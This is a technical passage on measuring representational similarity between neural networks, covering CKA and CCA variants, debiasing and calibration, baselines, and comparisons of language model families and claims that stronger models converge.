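RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows. When σ is large, the exponential is close to 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²), and centering removes the constant 1 and leaves a table of squared distances, which is equivalent to a table of dot products. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) gives the remaining difference as order 1/σ², so doubling a large bandwidth cuts it to about a quarter. The bandwidth at which RBF CKA starts to behave almost linearly is roughly the largest distance between examples divided by the median distance, so a few extreme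 examples can raise it.

### One example, four scores

A small example shows how differently the measures treat variance. Take three columns of length 1 that are uncorrelated with one another:

- u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2
- u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2
- u₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

Suppose X has a strong neuron, 10u₁, with values of ±5, and a weak neuron, u₂, with values of ±0.5. We can compare X with Y = [10u₁, u₃], which differs only in the weak neuron, and then with Y = [10u₃, u₂], which differs only in the strong one.

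| Score | Same strong neuron | Same weak neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA at 99% | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Mean CCA is 0.5 in both comparisons because each has one correlation of 1 and one of 0, and the average doesn't depend on which neuron is stronger.

SVCCA drops the weak neuron from every matrix because the strong one carries 100/101, or 99.01%, of the variance. It then compares u₁ with itself in the first case and with u₃ in the second. These results depend heavily on the 99% cutoff. If the weak neurons were 1% larger, the strong ones would carry 98.99% of the variance, SVCCA would keep both components, and both scores would be 0.5.

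PWCCA keeps both directions and weights each by the size of the activations along it, which is 10 for one and 1 for the other. The shared direction gets 10/11 of the weight in the first comparison and 1/11 in the second. In their study of language models, Wu and colleagues apply the 99% filter before computing PWCCA, which would change these weights to 1 and 0. A PWCCA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers filtered the activations first.

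For linear CKA, YᵀX has only one nonzero entry in each comparison. In the first, the entry is 10 × 10 = 100, and its square is 10,000. In the second, the entry and its square are both 1. The denominator is 10,001 both times, so the CKA scores are 0.9999 and 0.0001. The strong neuron's activations are ten times as large as the weak one's, so its variance is 100 times as large, and CKA multiplies the variances from the two layers. A match between strong neurons therefore counts 10,000 times as much as a match between weak ones. This weighting is reasonable if the weak neuron is noise, but misleading if later layers rely on it.

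### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues supported CKA with the layer-matching check mentioned earlier, in which a good measure should match each layer to the corresponding layer in a network trained from a different random seed. They ran the check on image networks and Transformers.

The first test was to match each layer in one network to the corresponding layer in another, using ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each network had nine layers, excluding the output layer, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time. None of the CCA-based measures exceeded 15.1%, and changing SVCCA's cutoff did not help.

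The second test used ten Transformer encoders, the parts of translation models that read the input sentence. Kornblith and colleagues trained them to translate English into German and ran them on 75,804 tokens. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, so guessing the matching sublayer would be right about 8% of the time. The sublayers alternated between attention and a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Each sublayer normalized each token's vector, multiplied each neuron by its own scaling factor, applied attention or the feed-forward network, and added a residual connection. The researchers recorded activations after each of these four operations.

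The table gives the percentage of layers that each measure matched correctly. The numbers after "RBF CKA" are the bandwidths as fractions of the median distance.

| Measure | Image networks | Transformer: normalization | Transformer: scaling | Transformer: attention or feed-forward | Transformer: residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
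| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| RBF CKA, 0.4 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF CKA, 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

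On the Transformers, every measure did far better than chance, and linear CKA was no longer the best. Even the plain average of canonical correlations, which had failed almost completely on the image networks, beat linear CKA at three of the four sites. Linear CKA did worst after the residual connection, whose output the Transformer passes to its next sublayer.

One likely reason for the reversal is that the Transformer's layers all had the same width, while the image network's layers varied. A measure whose scores depend on width could keep giving the same layer the highest score because of its width alone, which might explain why mean CCA did worse than guessing. Normalization matters in a similar way, since linear HSIC, which is CKA without the final division, matched only 22.2% of the image networks' layers.

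Linear CKA clearly beat the CCA-based measures after only one operation, scaling. Scaling multiplies each neuron by its own factor, which is an invertible linear transformation, so CCA gives identical scores before and after it. Linear CKA's score rose from 78.6% to 95.6%. After scaling, linear CKA also showed that attention sublayers resembled other attention sublayers more than feed-forward ones. This pattern appeared consistently across the ten encoders, and the other methods missed it. Activation sizes therefore contained information about the layers, and CCA discards that information.

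The choice of bandwidth also mattered more for Transformers. RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4 was the best measure at three of the four sites. After normalization, its accuracy was 92.3% at that bandwidth, but only 76.5% at 0.2 and 80.8% at 0.8. Kornblith and colleagues used linear CKA for most of their work because the two kernels usually gave similar results, although they did not in the Transformer experiments.

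A later test was more favorable to CKA. *ContraSim* (Rahamim and Belinkov, 2023) compared BERT models that differed only in their starting weights, using about 5,000 word representations each from the Penn Treebank and WikiText, two collections of English text. Averaged over five pairs of models, linear CKA found the corresponding layer 71.7% of the time on the Penn Treebank and 76.7% on WikiText, compared with 38.3% and 55.0% for PWCCA. The smaller sample, with only about 6.5 words for each of the 768 neurons in a BERT layer, may have lowered PWCCA's accuracy.

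Rahamim and Belinkov also tested Transformers trained on images. Linear CKA matched 78.2% of their layers on CIFAR-10 and 74.5% on the related CIFAR-100, still ahead of PWCCA but well short of 99.3%. This suggests that the design of the network matters at least as much as whether it processes text or images. Their own measure, ContraSim, reached 100% when they trained and tested it on the same dataset, and between 85% and 94% when they tested it on the other one. ContraSim had an advantage because it was trained to match the same layer across models, but its accuracy shows that the activations contain information about layer position that CKA does not capture.

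The strongest argument for CKA thus came from vision, and it is much weaker for language models. Klabunde and colleagues reviewed several layer-matching studies and found that no measure was consistently best. CKA still has some practical advantages. It needs no variance cutoff, treats both layers symmetrically and avoids the perfect scores that CCA necessarily gives on small samples.

Layer matching also tests only whether a measure ranks layers correctly, not what a particular score means. Csiszárik and colleagues inserted a linear layer into an image network and trained that layer to lower the CKA between its input and output activations while preserving the network's accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. Networks of the same general type trained from different starting weights had an average CKA of 0.92 after a linear layer had aligned them. A score of 0.7 therefore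 doesn't necessarily mean that the rest of the network can no longer use the representation.

Researchers studying language models still rely on the 2019 results. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes CKA as a measure that can recover correspondences between networks with different starting weights, citing Kornblith and colleagues. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses linear CKA as its main measure to compare all 91 pairs of 14 language models, taking activations at the last token of each input. It also reports SVCCA and the overlap between each example's five nearest neighbors in the two models, so its conclusions do not depend only on CKA.

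## Choosing the text, the layers and the baselines

A similarity score between two models depends on the text, the layers and the way tokens are turned into matrix rows, so researchers have to choose these before computing it. They also need a baseline, because a CKA of 0.6 can indicate close agreement in one setup and no meaningful similarity in another.

### The text

Most researchers use ordinary running text, which is easy to obtain and resembles the models' training data. But topic, vocabulary, syntax and meaning all vary at once in such text, as Wu and Khosla (2026) point out in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. A high similarity score could therefore come from any of them.

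Controlled sets of sentences help identify which properties of the text affect similarity scores. Wu and Khosla compared 16 models, from encoder-only models to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, using RSA at the penultimate layer. Pairs of models had an average score of 0.48 across 150 varied sentences, 0.50 across sentences with the same meaning but different wording, and 0.33 across sentences with the same syntactic form but different content words. The models, layer and measure were the same, so the drop came from the choice of sentences.

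Scores for image models also depend on the data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) reports linear CKA for 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Pairs with very high or very low average similarity kept similar scores across datasets, but the scores of pairs in the middle varied much more. A ranking of model pairs from one dataset may therefore not hold on another. Repeating the analysis on a second text is an easy way to check. Wu and colleagues did this for their Penn Treebank results, which stayed consistent.

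### Tokens, words or whole texts

Each row of the activation matrix can stand for a token, a word or a whole text. Using tokens gives far more rows, but tokens from the same sentence share a context, so they carry less independent information than the same number of tokens from unrelated sentences. Common words such as "the" also take up many of the rows. Using whole texts avoids both problems and suits questions about meaning or topic, but thousands of rows then require thousands of texts.

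Token rows are straightforward only if both models split text in the same way. One model might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able" while another keeps it whole. There are three common-sense solutions:

- Keep the last piece of each word, as Wu and colleagues did. This suits models that read from left to right, because only the last piece's vector can reflect the whole word.
- Average the pieces. This treats all models alike but blends vectors that may have different roles.
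- Keep only the words that both models leave whole. This gives clean pairs but favors common words, which tokenizers split less often.

To represent a whole text, researchers usually take the last token's vector or average the vectors of all tokens, which is called mean pooling. In a left-to-right model such as GPT or Llama, only the last token has access to the entire text. However, the model also uses that token's vector to predict the next token, so the vector may depend heavily on how the text ends. Mean pooling depends less on the ending and works the same way for left-to-right models and BERT, but it obscures word order and includes the vectors of early tokens, which reflect little context. Wu and Khosla use mean pooling and leave out padding and special tokens, such as start-of-text markers. Gröger and colleagues also use mean pooling for language models.

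*Convergence Without Understanding* compares models at the last token of each problem, which may have distorted one of its results. Linear CKA between models was 0.944 in the middle layers but 0.000 at the embedding layer, where a token's vector does not yet depend on context. The paper attributes the zero to the models' different vocabularies, but plain CKA normally gives even unrelated representations a positive score. More likely, the prompts all ended with the same token. Each model would then have the same embedding for every prompt, and centering would leave only zeros.

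### Where to read the activations

A Transformer block has several places to record activations. The most common is the residual stream, the running vector to which each attention or feed-forward step adds its output. It contains everything that later layers can use. But each layer changes it only by addition, so neighboring layers tend to look similar even if each one computes something different. To study what a particular layer contributes, it is better to record the output of its attention or feed-forward step before it is added.

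Mixing these places in one heatmap is misleading because it can produce the checkerboard pattern described earlier. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) also reports this pattern in image networks.

Researchers also have to choose whether to record activations before or after normalization. Normalization rescales each token's vector separately. CKA is unaffected by rescaling the whole matrix, but not by rescaling tokens by different amounts, so the choice can change the score, and it mattered in the layer-matching results for translation models. A single direction can also dominate the variance of the residual stream, and linear CKA then measures little else.

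When two models have different numbers of layers, their layers have no obvious one-to-one match. Researchers can compare layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 12 of 24 with layer 16 of 32, or score every pair of layers. Reporting only the best-matching pair inflates the score, because the highest of many scores is partly due to chance.

### Sample size and the debiased estimate

CKA avoids the perfect scores that CCA gives wide layers on small samples. Its usual estimate is still too high in these cases, because the diagonal of the similarity tables contains each example's similarity to itself.

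Consider two unrelated layers of p neurons, with n examples and random activations of mean 0 and variance 1. In each layer's table of dot products between examples, the diagonal entries are about p, while the other entries can be positive or negative and are typically about √p in size. If p is much larger than n, the diagonal dominates both tables, so they look almost the same. When the two tables are multiplied entry by entry and the products are summed, the diagonals add about np² and the other products roughly cancel out. When a table is multiplied by itself in the same way, the other products do not cancel, and they add about n²p. The score is therefore about np²/(np² + n²p), or p/(p + n).

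Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a more exact approximation for layers of any two widths:

chance CKA ≈ √( p₁p₂ / ((p₁ + n + 1)(p₂ + n + 1)) )

For two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons, this formula gives the following scores:

| Examples | Plain linear CKA expected by chance |
|---|---|
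| 800 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 0.58 |
| 20,000 | 0.17 |
| 75,804 | 0.05 |

These values are for layers whose variance is spread evenly over all directions. Real layers usually concentrate it in fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower, like those of narrower layers. In a very small sample, however, almost any two layers get a high score. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports a CKA of 0.912 for the five problems that all 14 models solved, and says that the small sample probably contributed to this result. With five examples, even random vectors of 4,096 numbers would score above 0.99.

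Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the bias by comparing a 1,024-by-1,024 random matrix with others that had 10 to 250,000 columns. According to the formula, plain CKA should rise from 0.07 at 10 columns to 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. The debiased version correctly showed no similarity at any width.

The correction comes from Le Song and colleagues, who published an unbiased estimate of HSIC in 2007. It sets the diagonals of the two similarity tables to zero, which gives K̃ and L̃, and then computes

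HSIC₁(K, L) = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

Here 1 is a column of ones, so 1ᵀK̃1 is the sum of all entries in K̃. The first term adds up the products of matching entries, as before, and the other two account for centering without the diagonal. Debiased CKA replaces HSIC with HSIC₁ in both the numerator and the denominator. It needs at least four examples and can be slightly negative when two representations are unrelated. For networks A and C from the earlier examples, debiasing lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.88.

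Murphy and colleagues also tested the correction on real data, comparing brain scans of people looking at 720 images with the layers of an image network. Plain CKA was only slightly higher when scans and images were correctly paired than when the pairs were shuffled. Debiased CKA was close to zero for shuffled pairs, but positive for correct pairs in some brain areas. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports the same check with 25,000 examples and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, where shuffled pairs scored at most 0.00054.

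Debiased CKA is still a biased estimate. HSIC₁ is unbiased, but a ratio of unbiased estimates generally isn't, and *Centered Kernel Distance* includes a proof that no unbiased estimate of CKA exists. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) also addresses the bias from recording only some of the neurons. That bias matters for brain recordings, but researchers can usually read every neuron in a language model's layer.

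A large sample creates a different problem, because a similarity table for 75,804 tokens takes up about 23 gigabytes at standard precision. Nguyen and colleagues avoid building it by splitting the examples into k minibatches:

CKA = Σᵢ HSIC₁(Kᵢ, Lᵢ) / √( Σᵢ HSIC₁(Kᵢ, Kᵢ) · Σᵢ HSIC₁(Lᵢ, Lᵢ) )

Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the tables for minibatch i. The formula sums over the minibatches before dividing, so the result is not the same as the average of their CKA scores. Nguyen and colleagues used minibatches of 256 images, went through the test set ten times, and proved that the estimate converges to the value for the whole dataset. *Objectives Matter* (2023) reports no noticeable differences between minibatches of 32 and 1,024 images for vision Transformers. Using plain HSIC in the minibatches would bring the bias back, and the bias would be larger for smaller minibatches.

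The number of examples needed depends on the data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* reports that 10,000 varied images gave accurate linear CKA scores for a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million. For text, researchers can compute the score on larger and larger samples until it stops changing.

### What the shared input contributes

Even with unlimited examples, two models can look similar only because they receive the same input. If two sentences share most of their words, almost any network will give them similar representations, at least in its early layers.

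Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this with image networks in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one. On 20 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99. A pretrained network and its fine-tuned version, which should have much more in common, scored 0.95. They used plain CKA, so the tiny sample probably raised both scores as well.

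Their solution is to subtract the part of each similarity table that the input explains. If K⁰ contains the similarities between the inputs themselves, the adjusted table is

dK = K − α̂K⁰

where α̂ is the regression coefficient that makes the remainder as small as possible. After removing any negative eigenvalues from the adjusted tables, they compute CKA as usual. The random networks then scored 0.43, and the pretrained and fine-tuned pair scored 0.72.

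They also tested the method on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, which they fine-tuned separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian sentences. They expected the model to change more when the fine-tuning language was less like English. Plain CKA between the pretrained and fine-tuned models did not follow this pattern (rank correlation −0.36), but the adjusted version did (0.92). This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers only four languages.

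The adjustment works best in early layers. In a test of whether CKA could distinguish trained image networks from random ones, the adjusted version succeeded every time in the first four of eight blocks, but at most 4% of the time in the last four. The method assumes that the input's influence is additive, which becomes less plausible with depth. Text also has no pixel values to compare, so researchers have to choose what represents the input, such as the token embeddings. The adjustment may also remove similarities of interest, because a good model should keep some of the similarities between sentences.

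### Ceilings and floors

Comparing two models that differ only in their random seed gives a practical ceiling for similarity scores. If they score 0.7, a score of 0.65 between two different architectures is high. The ceiling can be surprisingly low. Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez found one of 0.64 with SVCCA for recurrent language models. A ceiling only helps to interpret scores from the same text, layer and measure. Training a model twice is expensive, so this baseline is often unavailable for the largest models.

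Untrained models provide a baseline for how much similarity to expect without learning. They have the same architecture as the trained models and receive the same text, so any similarity between them comes from the architecture, the input or the similarity estimate itself. Wu and colleagues found that untrained models from the same family, GPT-2 or XLNet, were more similar to each other than to models from the other family, so the baseline needs to use the same architectures as the main comparison. If the models were trained on labeled data, a model trained on shuffled labels is another useful baseline, because it has been trained but could not learn any real connection between text and labels.

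Untrained models can even score higher than trained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained language models and 0.612 for trained ones, and concludes that training drives models apart. But it uses plain CKA on 800 problems, and the table above gives a chance score of 0.84 for 4,096 neurons and 800 examples, so much of the 0.864 could be bias. Training tends to concentrate variance in fewer directions, which would reduce the bias and lower the score even if the models had not grown apart.

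The paper's nearest-neighbor measure is more convincing. The overlap was 59% for untrained models and 44% for trained ones, and chance would give less than 1%. The representations of untrained models do seem to be more alike in which problems are close together, perhaps because they mostly preserve similarities in the wording.

### Permutation tests and bootstrap intervals

A permutation test checks whether a score is higher than chance. Researchers keep X as it is, shuffle the rows of Y so that they no longer belong to the same examples, and compute the score again. They repeat this K times and calculate

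p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles, which makes the smallest possible p-value about 0.005. The shuffles take little time for CKA, because the similarity tables are computed once and then reordered. CCA-based measures take longer because each shuffle requires a new decomposition.

This test is easy to pass. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, using images and their captions, and every pair was significantly more similar than chance. The test cannot replace an untrained baseline, because shuffling also removes the effect of the shared input. Two untrained models can therefore pass just because they received the same sentences.

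Bootstrap intervals show how much a score might change with a different sample of text. The usual method draws n examples with replacement, computes the score, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. With debiased CKA, this method brings back most of the bias, because a sample drawn with replacement contains about n/2 pairs of identical examples. Their similarities are off the diagonal of the similarity matrix, where debiasing does not remove them. Ignoring the similarities between copies avoids the problem, as does drawing smaller samples without replacement.

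*Centered Kernel Distance* warns that the bootstrap is unreliable for its distance measure when two representations are nearly identical, and recommends alternatives such as a permutation test in that case. Confidence intervals across pairs of models are too narrow if they treat the pairs as independent, because the pairs share models. With sixteen models, for example, each model appears in 15 of the 120 pairs. It is safer to resample whole models rather than individual pairs.

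### Calibrating for width and for the best-matching layers

Gröger and colleagues turn the permutation test into a correction that works with any similarity measure. They start by sorting the real score and the K shuffled ones. The threshold τ is the score below which about 95% of them fall, which is the 191st lowest of 201 when K = 200. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 )

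where s is the real score and s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. Anything at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1.

Suppose two layers of 4,096 neurons have a plain CKA of 0.70. With 3,000 sentences, the threshold might be 0.58, so the calibrated score would be (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.29. With 20,000 tokens, the threshold might be 0.17, and the score would be (0.70 − 0.17)/(1 − 0.17) = 0.64.

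The correction is also necessary when the models really are similar. For a simple case with a shared signal, Gröger and colleagues prove that plain CKA approaches 1 as layers get wider if the number of examples stays fixed, however weak the signal is. In their tests, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

Calibration can also correct for picking the best-matching layers, which debiasing cannot. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. The highest of 1,024 scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 144, even if the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues handle this in four steps:

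1. Score every pair of layers and record the maximum.
2. Shuffle the examples of one model, using the same order for all its layers.
3. Score every pair again, record the new maximum, and repeat this K times.
4. Find the threshold among these maxima and apply the formula above.

In a test on made-up models with 2 to 128 layers of random numbers, the uncorrected maximum rose with the number of layers, while the calibrated maximum stayed stable. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum was not enough to correct for this. On real models, the full method removed much of the apparent convergence between larger models under CKA.

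The method assumes that the rows are interchangeable, which is not true of tokens from the same sentence. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling in a way that preserves such groups. According to *Centered Kernel Distance*, a zero point found by resampling does not remove the bias that comes from sampling only some of the inputs and neurons. This bias is a bigger problem for brain recordings than for language models, where every neuron is available and more text is easy to get.

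Calibration also does not fully solve the problem of shared inputs. Gröger and colleagues found calibrated scores of zero when they fed the same random noise to unrelated random networks. But real sentences form groups by topic and wording, which even random networks can preserve.

### A checklist

1. Choose the text and the unit for each row, then repeat the analysis on a second text. If the ranking of model pairs changes, the result is specific to the first text.
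2. Match the rows across models. If a score that should be high is no better than with shuffled rows, they are probably misaligned.
3. Record activations at the same place in every block. A checkerboard in the heatmap suggests that different places have been mixed.
4. Use debiased CKA and try several sample sizes. If the score keeps falling as examples are added, the sample is too small or the estimate is still biased.
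5. Shuffle one model's rows. If debiased CKA does not drop to about zero, look for duplicate examples or an error in the code.
6. Score untrained models on the same text. If they do as well as the trained ones, the score says little about learning.
7. Score two random seeds if they are available. If different architectures score higher than two seeds of the same one, check whether the samples, layers and widths match.
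8. Calibrate the number that will be reported, including any maximum over layers. If shuffled data still give higher scores for deeper models, the correction has missed the selection step.
9. Add intervals. If the original score lies below its entire bootstrap interval, repeated examples are probably inflating the resampled scores.

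## Comparing architectures and model families

The first broad comparison of language model designs covered ten models from 2018 and 2019. Wu and colleagues picked models that differed in architecture, depth and training objective:

- three versions of ELMo: the original recurrent network with two layers, a recurrent one with four, and a Transformer version
- GPT and two sizes of GPT-2, which are Transformers that read from left to right
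- two sizes of BERT, a Transformer that learns to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides
- two sizes of XLNet, a Transformer that learns to predict words in many different orders

They ran all ten on the development set of the Penn Treebank and compared their neurons, layers and attention.

### Similar layers, different neurons

Linear CKA between different models was fairly high even though few of their neurons matched. SVCCA and PWCCA also showed similarity, but less of it. The highest scores between models came from linear regressions that predicted each neuron in one layer from all the neurons in another. Such a regression always fits at least as well as the best single neuron, so part of its advantage over matching single neurons is automatic, but the high scores suggest that the models distribute much the same information differently across their neurons.

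For attention, the pattern was reversed. A Transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights for how much every token contributes to every other. Wu and colleagues matched each head with the most similar head in another model, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Between models, these scores were higher than the linear CKA scores for all of a layer's heads together. Different models may therefore share some individual heads but not the whole set. However, the two scores have different scales, so the contrast is only suggestive.

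Layers at the same relative depth usually match across models, but XLNet's lower layers resembled BERT's higher layers. Wu and colleagues suspected that XLNet's training objective was responsible. Consistent with this, their probing experiments found that doing well on language tasks required features from BERT's higher layers, but only from XLNet's lower and middle layers.

### Architecture or training data?

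Models from the same family were the most similar to each other. Design and training data are usually shared within a family and differ between families, so either could explain the clustering. The Transformer version of ELMo resembled the recurrent ELMo models and GPT more than it resembled BERT or XLNet, which suggests that the training objective matters too.

The untrained GPT-2 and XLNet models mentioned earlier had seen no data but still clustered by family, so a family's design is enough to produce some similarity. The clustering might come from the tokenizers rather than the networks themselves. GPT-2 and XLNet split words into tokens differently, and two words that end in the same token under one tokenizer may end in different tokens under the other. The result also doesn't show how much the training data adds to the similarity of trained models.

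A better test would change the architecture and keep the data fixed. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *NinaXander*, although they tested whether two models' layers are interchangeable rather than computing only a similarity score. They used RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model, and Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, a Transformer. Both were pretrained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and then instruction-tuned on partly overlapping data. The models have the same tokenizer, and each has 32 layers with 4,096 neurons per layer.

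Kotama and colleagues trained a small network to convert one model's activations into the other's, leaving both models unchanged. They could then run the first layers of one model, convert the activations, and continue with the remaining layers of the other. A hybrid of Pythia's first five layers and RWKV's last 27 answered multiple-choice questions about as accurately as RWKV alone. No hybrid matched Pythia, the stronger model, and the hybrids became much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, which the converter was not trained on. The results show that a recurrent network and a Transformer can learn representations that are at least partly convertible. This was a favorable case, and the result may not hold for models with different tokenizers, sizes or training data.

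### Eleven models with 7 billion parameters

In *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) compared 11 models with about 7 billion parameters each, including Llama, Falcon, Pythia and GPT-J. None had been instruction-tuned. They compared the last token's representation in the last layer, using prompts from Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about common sense, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

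They used four measures that are all invariant to orthogonal transformation and isotropic scaling:

- orthogonal Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after the best rotation or reflection
- aligned cosine similarity, which compares the directions of each example's two vectors after such a rotation
- the size of the difference between the two models' tables of similarities
- Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of nearest neighbors that an example has in both models by the number it has in at least one

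On Winogrande, Falcon was an outlier under Procrustes and Jaccard, whereas GPT-J and OPT were outliers under the other two measures. The measures' rankings of model pairs had an average correlation of only 0.35 on Winogrande and 0.65 on HumanEval. Rankings also changed with the text, with an average correlation of 0.34 between the two datasets. GPT-J, which was not an outlier on Winogrande under Procrustes, became one on the code in HumanEval. Some of this change is expected because the models were trained on different amounts of code.

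Klabunde and colleagues concluded that representations do not seem to be universal across language models. Their evidence that some models are more unusual than others is stronger than their evidence about how similar the models are overall. Procrustes distance, for example, has no clear upper bound, so roughly equal scores for all pairs could mean that the models are all similar or all dissimilar.

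### Do stronger models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. They proposed that the representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, for three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best solution, and neural networks tend toward simple solutions.

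Their main measure was mutual nearest-neighbor overlap. For each example i, it finds the k nearest other examples in each model, which gives two sets, A(i) and B(i). The score is the average share of neighbors that the two sets have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

The four-word networks A and C from earlier show how much the overlap can depend on k. In both networks, cat's nearest neighbor is dog and bridge's is tunnel, so the overlap is 1 for k = 1. Cat's second neighbor is bridge in A but tunnel in C, and the other words differ in the same way, so the overlap is 0.5 for k = 2. The measure also doesn't account for the order of the neighbors or how far away they are.

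Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. They then compared vision models with three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), giving 1,024 images from Wikipedia to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models. For each pair of models, they used the two layers that matched best. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions' nearest neighbors in its representations overlapped with the images' nearest neighbors in the vision models' representations.

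The highest overlap was 0.16 for k = 10, so the models shared an average of 1.6 of every ten neighbors. Gröger and colleagues prove that unrelated representations have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here. Picking the best pair of layers raises this chance level somewhat, but 0.16 is still well above it. The overlap is also far below 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. Short captions may explain part of the gap, since the overlap increased when the captions described the images in more detail.

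The trend depends on some of the researchers' choices. They first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also counts exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Their argument is reasonable, but choosing a measure after seeing the results makes the evidence less convincing. Averaging over the caption's tokens also mattered, because the last token alone showed no strong alignment. These experiments compare vision models with each other and with language models, so they don't directly show that language models are converging with each other.

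Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and captions with their calibrated scores, which correct for the width of the layers and for choosing the best-matching pair. They checked how closely each score followed the language models' ranking by ability:

| Measure | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
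| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The uncorrected CKA trend was therefore largely due to stronger models being wider and deeper. Gröger and colleagues saw no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size, although the correlation of 0.45 is not zero. The trend in neighbor overlap remained after calibration, and they found a similar one between language models and larger video models. RBF CKA with a small bandwidth, which depends on the exact distances between close examples, showed no alignment after calibration. The models' representations became more similar in which examples are close together, but not in how close those examples are.

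A follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), tested this distinction by gradually making the criterion stricter. It counted a shared neighbor only if its distance was also nearly the same in both models. To compare overall structure, it applied the same rule to a sparse network of links connecting all the examples. With a loose tolerance, both local and overall structure were generally more similar for larger vision models. With a tolerance of 0.01, only 5.78% of the local agreement and 5.47% of the overall agreement remained. Using cosine similarities instead of distances gave much the same results. Convergence may therefore extend beyond small neighborhoods, as long as the measure doesn't require distances to match.

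### Agreement about close and distant sentences

Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models directly to see whether they agree more about sentences that are close together or far apart. Eight are encoders such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, two are GPT-2 models of different sizes, and six are newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The largest have 7 billion parameters. Most of the results again come from the second-to-last layer.

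Ordinary RSA gives every pair of sentences the same weight. Wu and Khosla introduced neighborhood-weighted RSA (NW-RSA), which can give more weight to close pairs. It takes three steps:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of sentences in each model, as 1 minus the correlation between their vectors.
2. Rank all the distances within each model. Let u be a pair's rank in the first model and v its rank in the second.
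3. Give each pair a weight w and compute the weighted correlation of the ranks:

NW-RSA = Σ w(u − ū)(v − v̄) / √( Σ w(u − ū)² · Σ w(v − v̄)² )

Here ū and v̄ are the weighted averages of the ranks, and the sums run over all pairs. In the simplest version, w is 1 if either sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbors in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise. When k is large enough to include all the sentences, every weight is 1 and the score equals ordinary RSA. A second version reduces the weights gradually with distance.

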